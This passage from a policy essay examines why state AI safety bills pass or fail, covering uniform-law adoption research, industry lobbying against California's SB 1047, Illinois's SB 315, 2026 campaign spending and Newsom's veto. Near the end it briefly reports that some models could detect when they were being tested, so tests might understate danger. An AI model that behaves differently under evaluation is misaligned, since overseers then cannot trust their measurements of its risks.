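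Smythe found something similar for a single act, the Uniform Sales Act, by following the 48 states year by year from 1906 to 1947. If a neighbouring state had already adopted the act, a state's odds of adopting it in a given year rose by almost 80%, even when no major railway or waterway connected the two. If any state on the same transport network had adopted it, the odds rose by about 12%. Manufacturing states were also more likely to adopt. Most of the states that never did were in the South, which traded less with the rest of the country and resisted legal unification. These results suggest that states adopted the act to have the same sales law as the places they sold to.

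The 1996 study also found that states with fewer legislative resources enacted more of the ULC's drafts, perhaps because they had fewer people to write their own. Drafts labelled "uniform" were adopted more widely than drafts labelled "model", but the "uniform" label already reflects the ULC's forecast of adoption, so this result may only show that the commission forecasts reasonably well. A model act can still be widely adopted. The American Bar Association (ABA) published its Model Business Corporation Act in 1950, and 36 jurisdictions now have some form of it. The ULC's own act on the same subject, listed in the table above, began as a uniform act, and almost no jurisdictions adopted it.

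Ribstein and Kobayashi concluded that the ULC had proposed many laws for which uniformity was not worthwhile, and that its influence had helped some of them pass. By 2009 they suspected that it was also making state laws less alike. Their evidence was the Uniform Limited Liability Company Act of the mid-1990s, which few states had enacted. A uniform text that only a few states adopt becomes one more variant, and if states were already copying each other, it may draw some of them away from the common version. Kobayashi attributes the problem to the political methods the ULC uses to promote uniformity, and so expects other drafting bodies to have it too.

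One act is little evidence for such a broad claim, and the act's later history weakens the claim further. The ULC revised the company act in 2006, and by 2020 about 20 jurisdictions, including California and Florida, had a version of it. That is still a minority, but it looks more like the slow progress of the probate code than like a self-defeating process.

### What private drafting bodies tend to write

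The studies above take the drafts as given and ask which ones pass. Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott, two law professors, asked what sort of draft a body like the ULC or the ALI will write in the first place. Schwartz, in *The political economy of private legislatures*, their joint article of 1995, treats such bodies as legislatures whose members have their own preferences and limited information, and which interest groups therefore try to influence. Schwartz, in *The Still Questionable Role of Private Legislatures*, restates the predictions:

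- The body will prefer the status quo and reject serious reforms.
- If a single interest group lobbies it, it will write precise rules, which that group can shape to its advantage.
- If it doesn't face that kind of one-sided lobbying, it will write vague standards or be unable to agree on anything.

Maxeiner's account of the ULC supports the first prediction. Sponsors present uniform acts to legislators as technical improvements to existing law, and an act can fail merely because it is perceived as new. He also reports a common belief that industry has "captured" some projects, because the affected companies are the ones that attend the drafting meetings, which are open to everyone.

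*Modeling the Uniform Law "Process"*, a comment on a later article by Scott, expresses scepticism about the model, as earlier critics did, and offers competing explanations for the same results. This scepticism seems fair, because drafters might write a cautious draft in response to their incentives, or equally because they know a bold one will not pass.

Linarelli, in *The Economics of Uniform Laws and Uniform Lawmaking*, makes the more basic objection that critics compare drafting bodies with an ideal lawmaker that doesn't exist. Interest groups lobby ordinary legislatures too, so critics should ask whether a drafting body produces better law than a legislature would on its own. He adds that few of these theories are easy to test. The objection matters for AI safety because the realistic alternative to an expert draft is a bill that a legislator's office and some lobbyists wrote in a few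 weeks.

### Business-backed model bills

Companies and their allies also offer finished bills to the states, and these seem to be enacted somewhat more often than average. The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez studied the model bills of ALEC, the group behind the Right to Compute Act, in his 2014 article *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* He found that legislators relied on them most when they lacked the time and staff to write their own, especially if they already sympathised with business. This matches what Ribstein and Kobayashi had found for the ULC. It suggests that short-staffed legislators want drafts whoever writes them, so any group with one ready can benefit.

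Later researchers used computers to search state bills for copied text. The best-known project, *Copy, Paste, Legislate* by USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity (2019), found more than 10,000 bills in eight years that were almost entirely copies of model legislation. More than 2,100 of them became law, or about 21%, nearly twice the rate for AI bills in 2025.

The comparison is rough because the copied bills came from advocacy groups as well as companies, and many were on subjects with no organised opposition. Text matching also misses bills whose sponsors rewrote the model before introducing them, which is how much of the dilution happens. But industry drafts can clearly be adopted widely. The Motion Picture Association of America persuaded Congress and 41 states to adopt its model law against filming in cinemas, which hardly anyone had a reason to lobby against.

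### Three technology drafts

Three of the ULC's earlier attempts to legislate for new technology are closer to AI safety than sales law or probate are.

The **Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act** (UCITA) began in the 1990s as a new part of the UCC covering software licences. The most disputed question was whether buyers should be bound by licence terms inside the box, which they could not read before paying. Under the draft, they were bound if they then accepted the terms, for instance by starting to use the program, and the terms were not unconscionable. A buyer who refused the terms could return the product for a refund.

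*Uniformity, Choice of Law and Software Sales* (Kobayashi and Ribstein, 1999) describes objections to the draft from consumer groups, academics, the Federal Trade Commission, librarians and much of the media industry. In April 1999 the American Law Institute and the ULC gave up on making the draft part of the UCC, and that July the ULC alone approved it as a separate act. Kobayashi and Ribstein predicted that many states would refuse it, rewrite it, or pass it and then limit it through other laws.

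Virginia and Maryland passed the act in 2000, and no other state followed. Iowa, North Carolina, West Virginia and Vermont passed laws to protect their residents from it, because a software company could write into its licences that Virginia law applied and so use the act against customers in states that had never adopted it. Kobayashi and Ribstein had argued that wide adoption hardly mattered as long as the parties could choose their law. The four opposing states evidently agreed that the act could spread this way, but objected to the result. The ULC stopped promoting the act in 2003.

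The ULC's delegations approved the **Uniform Personal Data Protection Act** by 52 votes to 1 in July 2021, after states had begun passing their own privacy laws. California had had one for three years, and Virginia had passed one that March that companies found more acceptable and that included a right to deletion. Privacy groups attacked the uniform act as too weak. It gave people no right to have their data deleted, and it let companies use data without consent for purposes it classed as compatible with the reason for collecting it, including targeted advertising.

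Lawyers from every state approved the uniform act almost unanimously. Legislators introduced it in Nebraska, Oklahoma and Washington, D.C., in 2022, but no jurisdiction is known to have enacted it. Privacy World's *Adding to the Count* (2026) counted 20 state privacy laws at the start of 2026 and 24 by the middle of the year, including Oklahoma's. Byte Back (2026) describes them as following a "largely uniform framework", with California as the main exception because it alone covers data about employees and business contacts. The states reached this near-uniformity by copying Virginia's earlier law. Kobayashi and Ribstein had argued in 1999 that useful uniformity should emerge spontaneously in this way. This also suggests that experts who spend years perfecting a draft risk finding that states have already copied another state's law.

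The **Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act** (2019) dealt with driverless cars and was designed to be easy to adopt. Its sections matched a typical state vehicle code, so that a legislature could insert them into its own, and it relied on the registration system that every state already runs. A company would declare itself the "automated driving provider" for its vehicles and become their legal driver whenever they drove themselves. A vehicle without such a provider could not be registered as automated.

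This draft has not become the common text, even though uniform rules would seem useful for cars that cross state lines. California, Arizona and Texas, where driverless taxis first became a real business, regulate them under their own rules and began doing so before the ULC finished the draft. A company can also start in the states whose rules it likes, so differences between states are less of an obstacle than they seem.

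### What the record predicts for AI safety drafts

By Ribstein and Kobayashi's test, frontier AI safety is a good subject for a uniform law. Developers release a model in every state at once, and the victims of a catastrophe, like accident victims, would have had no chance to choose by contract which state's law applies.

But the test measures what the states would gain together, and a single state may gain little by joining. The sales act became more useful to a state when its neighbours adopted it, whereas a law on safety frameworks probably becomes less useful. Once a developer has published a framework to satisfy California, people in Ohio can read it too, and an audit that New York requires also protects Texans. Ohio would gain little more by passing the same law, and might annoy an industry it hopes to attract. Remedies are an exception. A right to sue under California's law would not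 necessarily help someone injured in Ohio, so a state has more reason to pass that part itself, though companies dislike it.

Both the ULC's drafts and ALEC's do best in states with weak legislatures, but the states interested in AI safety, such as California, New York and Illinois, have some of the best-staffed legislatures in the country. Montana, which enacted a right to compute, has a part-time legislature that meets every other year. Four states are too few to prove anything, but the pattern makes sense. A legislature with few staff might enact a finished safety draft unchanged, though few such legislatures have shown interest in the subject. Those that are interested have enough staff to rewrite the draft, so they are the least likely to adopt it in full.

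Schwartz and Scott would expect drafters in this field to produce vague standards or nothing, because well-organised groups disagree about almost every duty. Their theory is about private bodies and applies less directly to a legislature. Still, the ULC and the ALI have produced nothing on catastrophic risk, and SB 53 leaves the content of a safety framework largely to the developer. CAIP avoided vagueness by writing its drafts without its opponents, and faced their opposition later.

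By 1991, more than half of the ULC's acts had been enacted in fewer than ten states, so a reasonable guess is that a new AI safety draft will also be enacted in fewer than ten, and quite possibly none. Three states had passed safety laws within a year of SB 53's signing. That is a respectable start compared with the UCC, which almost no state except Pennsylvania had enacted for several years.

The number of states also matters less here than it did for sales law. Several of the leading developers are based in California, and none can easily stay out of its market, so a strict law there would have covered most of what CAIP wanted to regulate. CAIP could therefore have achieved most of its aim despite a low enactment rate across the fifty states, but not without California, where the governor vetoed SB 1047 after the legislature passed it.

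### Does failure show that a draft was bad?

Some people see low adoption rates as a sign that legislatures are filtering drafts well. In their view, experts propose freely, states keep what is useful, and a draft that no state wants probably didn't merit enactment.

Ribstein and Kobayashi's main result is that states tend to adopt uniform acts where uniformity is useful, though a bad rule can still be useful to have in every state. The ULC's act on business corporations failed because states preferred the ABA's version. States that ignored the uniform privacy act gave their residents more rights than the act would have.

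UCITA is usually the main example, but it is a weaker one than it looks. Maxeiner points out that consumer groups attacked many provisions that did not go beyond existing law. *An Economic Assessment of UCITA* lists lower transaction costs and clearer interpretation of contracts among the act's likely benefits. Kobayashi and Ribstein thought its licence terms would probably not harm consumers, but they opposed a uniform act because software sales were changing too fast for anyone to know what the permanent rule should be. If they were right, the states rejected UCITA for a poor reason but still got a good result.

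The probate code is a clear case of vested interests slowing a draft's adoption. It offered a cheap and simple procedure for undisputed estates. Stein recounts that bonding companies and newspaper publishers, which both had a stake in the old system, joined the opposition. Adoption took decades, speeding up as lawyers who had studied the code at law school entered practice. Linarelli gives a similar explanation for Britain's refusal to ratify the UN convention on international sales, arguing that London's lawyers earned money from the differences between national laws.

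Even a good filter tells an observer little when it rejects nearly everything. Suppose that half of all drafts are good, and that a legislature passes 20% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. Overall it passes 12.5%, close to the real figure for AI bills. If a draft passes, the chance that it is good rises from 50% to 80%. If it fails, the chance falls only to

(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.46.

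These numbers are invented, but any filter that stops seven out of eight drafts will produce roughly similar results. Rejection by many states would be stronger evidence if each state examined the draft separately, but states seldom do.

There is even less evidence about the strict AI safety drafts. Congress never took up the Responsible AI Act, so no legislature has judged it. California's legislature passed SB 1047 after more than six months of hearings and amendments.

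## Industry opposition and industry support

Companies and their trade associations lobbied against SB 1047 throughout those months. The legislature passed it anyway, but the governor vetoed it. Opponents need to stop a bill at only one veto point. In the earlier illustration with five veto points, opponents who halve a draft's chance of clearing one of them cut its overall chance from 17% to about 8%, while supporters who guarantee that it clears one raise its overall chance only to 24%.

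### How companies influence a bill

Companies usually start with letters and testimony to the committees that hear a bill. A company often writes that it opposes the bill "unless amended", which is an offer to drop its opposition in return for specific changes. If the bill passes both chambers, companies can ask the governor to veto it. They can spend money for or against the legislators who write such bills. They can also endorse a milder bill, which gives legislators who want to act on AI an alternative to vote for.

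The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake tend to out-organise large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose that a safety law costs five developers $20 million a year each and is worth $1 a year to each of 300 million people. The benefits are three times the costs, but each developer could save $20 million a year by hiring lobbyists to defeat the law, while hardly anyone will write to a legislator over a dollar. Support is even harder to organise for laws that prevent catastrophes, because nobody can identify the people they saved.

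Legislatures do sometimes pass such laws, so this account is incomplete. The political scientist James Q. Wilson used the term "entrepreneurial politics" for the process in which a politician or campaigner takes up the cause of a scattered public, often after a scandal or disaster. Wiener did this for AI safety, with help from researchers and campaigners who cared about the subject far more than the average voter did.

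Money also seems to matter less than people expect. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 policy issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found that the better-funded side had only a slight advantage. But policy didn't change on most of the issues, which suits a company that wants no new law.

Olson's account also works best when an industry is united, and AI companies have disagreed about safety bills since 2024.

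### The campaign against SB 1047

Trade associations opposed the bill early. In May 2024, SIIA (2024), which represents software companies, and its allies told a Senate committee that the federal government was already dealing with the issue. Investors then opposed it too. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reported that Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, sent a letter with more than 130 founders. The venture capital association, NVCA (2024), sent a letter in August. Meta and Google also sent critical letters. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic all either lobbied against the bill or belonged to associations that did, though members may not agree with everything their associations do.

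AI researchers were divided. Fortune (2024) listed Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the supporters, and Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among the critics. Both camps had commercial ties. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist, and Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety backed the bill, advised Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk endorsed the bill in August.

Y Combinator argued that the bill could amount to a ban on open models, whose weights anyone can download, partly because of the shutdown requirement. Wiener (2024) replied on 1 July that a recent amendment had made clear that this requirement did not extend to downloaded copies. That answers the shutdown objection, but developers also had to judge before release whether a model could help to cause a critical harm. This standard would have been harder to meet for developers of open models than for those who kept their weights private,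 because people who download an open model can strip out its safeguards.

Y Combinator wrongly claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. The bill's perjury penalty covered only certificates that a developer knew to be false. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, made a better argument a month later. It wrote that executives would have to swear to estimates of very uncertain risks, so their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates useless. The legislature later removed the perjury clause.

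Wiener also argued that victims could already sue any developer under ordinary tort law, the law of compensation for injuries. Andreessen Horowitz replied that contracts between developers and their users often block negligence claims for purely financial losses. That is true, but it has little to do with a catastrophe, where most victims would have physical injuries and no contract with the developer.

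The firm was partly right about start-ups. It counted three existing models above the bill's threshold for fine-tuning, but developers had trained all three from scratch, and the clause applied only to models made by fine-tuning a covered model. The firm also complained that the clause had no minimum cost, and the final bill added one of $10 million.

The opponents' most political argument was that companies would leave. OpenAI (2024) warned on 21 August that the bill would push engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied, in a statement that Longterm Wiki reproduces, that moving would not help because the bill applied to any company doing business in the state. Andreessen Horowitz had objected that the text contained no such rule, and that courts presume a state's law stops at its borders. But it also claimed that the bill placed an unconstitutional burden on interstate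 commerce, which a law that companies could escape by moving their offices would be unlikely to do.

OpenAI's other main argument was that risks such as biological weapons concern national security and are the federal government's responsibility. It argued that states should deal with matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. The company took a different view two years later.

The Nation (2024) reported that Anthropic negotiated with Wiener, asking him to remove most enforcement that would apply before any harm occurred and to let developers write their own safety plans, with liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. The final bill partly met these requests by limiting most fines to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. Anthropic then gave the bill tentative support in a letter to Newsom.

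The trade associations still opposed the bill after it was amended. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies asked for a veto and wrote that no amendment could have fixed the bill. They still complained of liability "regardless of culpability", although the final text required only reasonable care. Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and others also called the amended bill fundamentally flawed, according to R Street Institute's *Elon Musk, OpenAI, Anthropic differ on California's AI safety bill*.

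Newsom might have vetoed the bill without any of these letters. A single case cannot show whether lobbying made the difference, and comparing many cases is difficult because companies lobby hardest against bills that are burdensome and likely to pass. A simple count of outcomes could therefore make lobbying look ineffective even if it worked.

Trade groups opposed the milder bills of 2025 in similar terms. Stateline's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* reports that an SIIA executive called SB 53 overly prescriptive and compared its faults to those of the vetoed bill, and that NetChoice asked New York's governor to veto the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety bill. SB 53 had no rule against releasing a dangerous model and no shutdown requirement. If an association objects to the vetoed bill and a milder one in much the same way, its opposition is poor evidence of how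 burdensome either one is.

### Illinois: two bills and a change of position

In early 2026 OpenAI supported SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would have protected developers from lawsuits. State senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced it on 4 February, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*.

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, covered disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion in property damage. The disaster had to be caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by an AI system acting without meaningful human involvement in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer that had published a safety protocol, followed it before release, and published a report on the model would be liable for such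 a disaster only if it had acted intentionally or recklessly. A developer could skip these steps for a model it did not expect to differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

A merely negligent developer could therefore have faced lawsuits over a disaster that killed 50 people, but not over a similar one that killed 5,000. The whole act would have lapsed if the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

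Two law professors criticised the bill in Munis (2026), *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*. Anat Lior said liability for highly dangerous activities does not usually depend on the defendant's state of mind. Gabriel Weil thought the bill would give developers almost complete protection in exchange for very little. OpenAI said the approach would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic announced in April that it opposed the bill, and supported SB 3261, which required safety and child protection plans and made developers liable for certain harms to children.

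The Illinois legislature passed a different bill, SB 315, in May. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, even though it required independent audits, which neither California nor New York had kept in its law. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says that "a key voice in the debate", presumably OpenAI, suddenly changed its position. The House passed the bill unanimously, the Senate passed it almost unanimously, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

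NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress still opposed SB 315. They argued that audits were premature because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or safety standards. Andreessen Horowitz had made nearly the same objection to SB 1047. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, replied that the audits would not begin until 2028, and that auditors would check only whether a company had followed its own framework. The second reply is stronger, because an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised without knowing whether they were the right tests. But it depends on companies making promises specific enough to check.

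OpenAI calls its reason for supporting state laws "reverse federalism". In Lehane (2026), *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, the company's chief global affairs officer argued on 15 July that states could create a national standard by passing matching laws, and that Congress could then adopt that standard. Lehane named three core elements: published safety frameworks with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warned that adding more would risk "policy creep" and a patchwork of laws. He also wanted states to leave highly technical reviews and major national security risks to federal experts.

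OpenAI's position changed less than its endorsements suggest. In both years it wanted a single standard and preferred a federal one. But by 2026 California and New York already had safety laws, so a similar third law would add fairly little to OpenAI's costs and would make it harder for other states to depart from the existing pattern. In a Daily Herald article, the company praised the audits as a more rigorous form of accountability. It may have meant this, though its conduct is equally consistent with commercial interest.

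### Campaign money in 2026

Two networks of political committees did most of the AI-related spending in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants light federal regulation. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. Public First, which started months later to oppose it, wants stricter rules. One group in the Public First network, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit in the network on condition that the money not go towards elections.

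Many of the advertisements had nothing to do with AI. One in Oregon praised a congresswoman for standing up to drug companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First's total is its own.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
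| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

CNBC counted a lower total of about $78.5 million, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, but the count covers only federal candidates and filings up to 20 October. About three-quarters of that money went to primaries. Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, since many of its candidates were in safe seats.

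Alex Bores wrote the RAISE Act as a member of the New York Assembly and then ran for Congress in Manhattan. He lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, 35% to 39%. Leading the Future counted this as a success, but Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, gives several reasons to doubt that. Pro-safety groups spent a total of $19 million on Bores, more than twice what his opponents spent against him. Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million in support from former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg. After winning, Lasher promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores.

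Scott Wiener beat Connie Chan, whom Nancy Pelosi had endorsed, and will succeed Pelosi in her San Francisco House seat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026). Pelosi had also opposed SB 1047. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. But Wiener was well known for his work on housing and transgender rights, and nobody can say how many people voted for him because of AI.

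Neither result shows that sponsoring an AI safety bill ends or makes a political career. Leading the Future may have intended its spending to influence other legislators. Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that part of the purpose was to warn politicians what would happen if they pushed for regulation without the industry's input. Bores had predicted in an Associated Press report carried by Newsday that the spending would deter other lawmakers. If he was right, the main effect would be bills that legislators never introduced, which researchers cannot count from case histories.

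The threat probably weakened during the year. In a survey that Rogelberg cited in June, voters ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues. By November, more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI staff protested. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then backed state AI rules that its funders oppose.

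Donations can still buy access. In a 2016 experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, a political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet with local members who were campaign donors. The group told a random subset of the offices about the donations, and senior officials in those offices made themselves available three to four times as often as in the others. The experiment did not measure votes, but a meeting may be enough for a company that wants one clause removed from a long bill.

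### Whether industry support means a law is weak

OpenAI supported both a liability shield and mandatory audits in the same state within a few months, so its support alone is poor evidence of how strict a law is. A company compares a bill with the outcome it expects if the bill fails. It may endorse a fairly demanding bill to avoid a worse one, or a very weak bill because it thinks that bill can pass.

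Industry support is better evidence than industry opposition about whether a law is workable. OpenAI and Anthropic will have to undergo the Illinois audits, and they know more about their own testing than NetChoice does. Their endorsement suggests that the audits are feasible, though smaller developers that later cross the threshold might find them more burdensome.

Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed or criticised SB 1047, and its thresholds exempted nearly all smaller companies. Andreessen Horowitz predicted that the bill's paperwork would favour big technology companies. Large companies sometimes support regulation because it hurts smaller rivals, but SB 1047 doesn't fit that pattern very well.

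The duties that companies resist are more informative than their endorsements. Wiener pointed out in 2024 that the large developers had already promised to do the safety testing that SB 1047 required. OpenAI still opposed the bill, which suggests that it objected more to the state's power to enforce the promise than to the testing. All three elements on Lehane's list let the developer decide when a model is safe enough to release. The laws OpenAI has endorsed are weak in the same way, even if they are useful, because none of them lets a state official stop a release that the developer considers safe. In the same article, Lehane accepted that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems to prevent harm, but he did not want states to do it.

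## Governors and presidents who block AI safety bills

A governor can stop a bill that most legislators support. SB 1047 passed the California Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (Bustamante, 2024). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The bill's supporters had enough votes in the Senate but were six short in the Assembly. California's legislature also has not overridden a governor since about 1980, so Governor Newsom's veto in September 2024 was in practice final.

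### Why executives refuse bills that legislatures accept

Voters tend to hold a governor responsible for the whole state's economy, but they rarely blame any one of California's 120 legislators when a company leaves. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and Meta, said the state needed a healthy technology sector to pay for its social programmes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). O'Boyle had an interest in saying so, but Newsom evidently had a similar concern. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he told a conference twelve days before the veto, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024).

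A governor would find it hard to show voters the benefit of preventing a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year and that a safety law halves it. Over a governor's last two years in office, the law lowers the chance from about 2% to about 1%. There is then about a 99% chance that the law makes no visible difference before the governor leaves, while a famous company's departure would make the news at once. Legislators face the same odds, but they share the blame with their colleagues.

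Executives also have to carry out the laws that legislatures pass. SB 1047 would have required Newsom's administration to set up a Board of Frontier Models and write rules for a kind of audit that hardly anyone had performed. If a disaster happened anyway, people would question whether the board had done its job.

Finally, a governor can ask for changes in return for a signature. In California this has to happen before the final vote, because the governor can't amend a bill that has passed. New York's governor can still negotiate amendments after passage, and did so with the RAISE Act. Newsom has bargained over other technology bills. When he vetoed a driverless-truck bill in the same week as SB 1047, he wrote that its supporters had not accepted the several amendments he had offered.

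Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, told KQED's *California Blinks* that Governor Newsom's office did not engage with his while the bill was in the legislature. If so, Newsom passed up his best chance to get a version he liked. He may have done so because a governor who negotiates a bill's text is more or less obliged to sign it.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted much of the sponsors' case. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that companies must adopt safety protocols, and that the state needed enforceable penalties. He also disagreed with one of OpenAI's main arguments against the bill, that states have no role in national security matters. He objected to how the bill chose what to regulate and to the evidence behind it.

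When he vetoed SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The release of the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model within months of the veto supported his technical point, because it showed that developers could reach a given level of performance with less computing than before. No state agency could have lowered the bill's cost threshold, so a dangerous model that cost less to train would have remained outside the law until the legislature amended it.

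Newsom's objection that SB 1047 covered only the largest models is a reason to widen the bill, or to pass it and then regulate smaller models too, but a poor reason to regulate neither. Mowshowitz argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that Newsom would have been more likely to veto a bill that covered more models. He was almost certainly right, because Newsom complained in the same passage about curtailing innovation, and a lower threshold would have covered the start-ups whose investors were already campaigning against the bill.

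Newsom also objected that SB 1047 took no account of where a model was used. He thought it wrong to apply strict standards to a large system's most basic functions, regardless of whether the system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. That objection makes sense for a risk like discrimination, which depends on whether a company uses a model to screen job applicants or to suggest recipes, but much less sense for the harms that SB 1047 covered. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can ask an ordinary chatbot, and the developer can't tell in advance which user will do so. The bill also didn't burden basic uses in the way that Newsom implied, because its safety duties fell on the model's developer. A shop that used the model to answer emails would have had no duties under the bill.

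Newsom's argument about evidence was stronger, at least in September 2024, when public evidence that AI models could seriously help someone build a weapon was still thin. He wanted any rules to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do and how fast they were improving, and he pointed to work by the federal AI Safety Institute and risk assessments by his own agencies. But evidence about a catastrophe that has not happened can only come from tests, forecasts and comparisons with other technologies. SB 1047 would have required developers to run such tests and report safety incidents, so it would have produced some of the evidence that Newsom said was missing.

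The sponsors replied on the day of the veto in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office. Wiener called any suggestion that the bill had no empirical basis "patently absurd", because leading AI researchers had helped to write it. This argument is weaker than it sounds, since equally well-known researchers had opposed the bill. Wiener had a stronger complaint that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund answered the point about evidence more directly, arguing that threats might appear quickly, so waiting for better evidence was a gamble with public safety.

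Another sponsor, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, blamed the technology industry's money. The Los Angeles Times found that more than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against a recall vote. Yet that month Newsom signed a law against "addictive feeds" for children that Chamber of Progress and NetChoice both opposed. His veto message also left out the main complaints about liability, shutdown rules and identity checks on customers of computing clusters that the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies had sent him three weeks earlier, though he may have agreed with them privately.

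Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, had a simpler explanation. He told KQED that few people in Sacramento could judge how the bill would affect the AI industry and many in the industry were warning of harm, so a veto may have seemed safer. Newsom came close to saying this when he remarked, days before the veto, that the decision on such a bill depended on how persuasive the last caller had been. Kousser's account would also explain why Newsom's stated reasons matched the bill's contents only loosely.

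### The expert report and the law that followed

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom announced that Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, would help the state develop "workable guardrails". He had signed 17 other AI bills in the previous 30 days, on subjects such as deepfakes, watermarks and the use of AI in health care, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). Li had publicly criticised SB 1047, so the bill's supporters had some reason to expect a report justifying the veto.

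The group published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025, took comments, and finished it in June (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report took no position on any particular bill. It described its approach as "trust but verify", meaning that the state should draw on what companies know about their own models but be able to check their claims. The group based this approach partly on the history of tobacco and energy companies, which had kept evidence of harm from the public while governments were deciding what to do.

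The report's proposals were mostly about information. It recommended that companies publish more about their safety practices and pre-release testing, and that the law protect employees who report dangers and outside researchers who test models in good faith. Developers would have to report harmful incidents to the government, while users could report them voluntarily. The report advised starting with a short list of reportable harms, because some earlier systems had collected so many reports that officials could not pick out the important ones. It also warned that companies might not comply, since compliance has been low even for mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions.

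Newsom's own experts were closer to Wiener than to the veto message on what evidence policy needs. They wrote that good policy could rest on modelling, simulation and historical comparison as well as on observed harm. They pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. They also found that direct evidence of danger had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Some models could often detect when they were being tested, so the tests might understate the danger.

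They were also less critical of thresholds than Newsom was, calling them imperfect but often necessary. A state could base a threshold on the developer's size, the training cost, the model's abilities or its effect on the public, and should be able to update it. This supports Newsom's call for adaptability, but not leaving large models unregulated because small ones might also be dangerous.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The California Governor's Office (2025) said that the new law built on the experts' recommendations. Wiener had introduced the bill in January, two months before the experts' draft came out, so the bill did not originate with them.

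Two of Newsom's three objections to SB 1047 also apply to SB 53, which he signed. SB 53 keeps the same computing threshold and puts its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. It also applies regardless of whether a model is used for something risky. So either Newsom had changed his mind about both points or they had never been decisive. SB 53 does demand less of developers, since it leaves out SB 1047's limit on what they could release.

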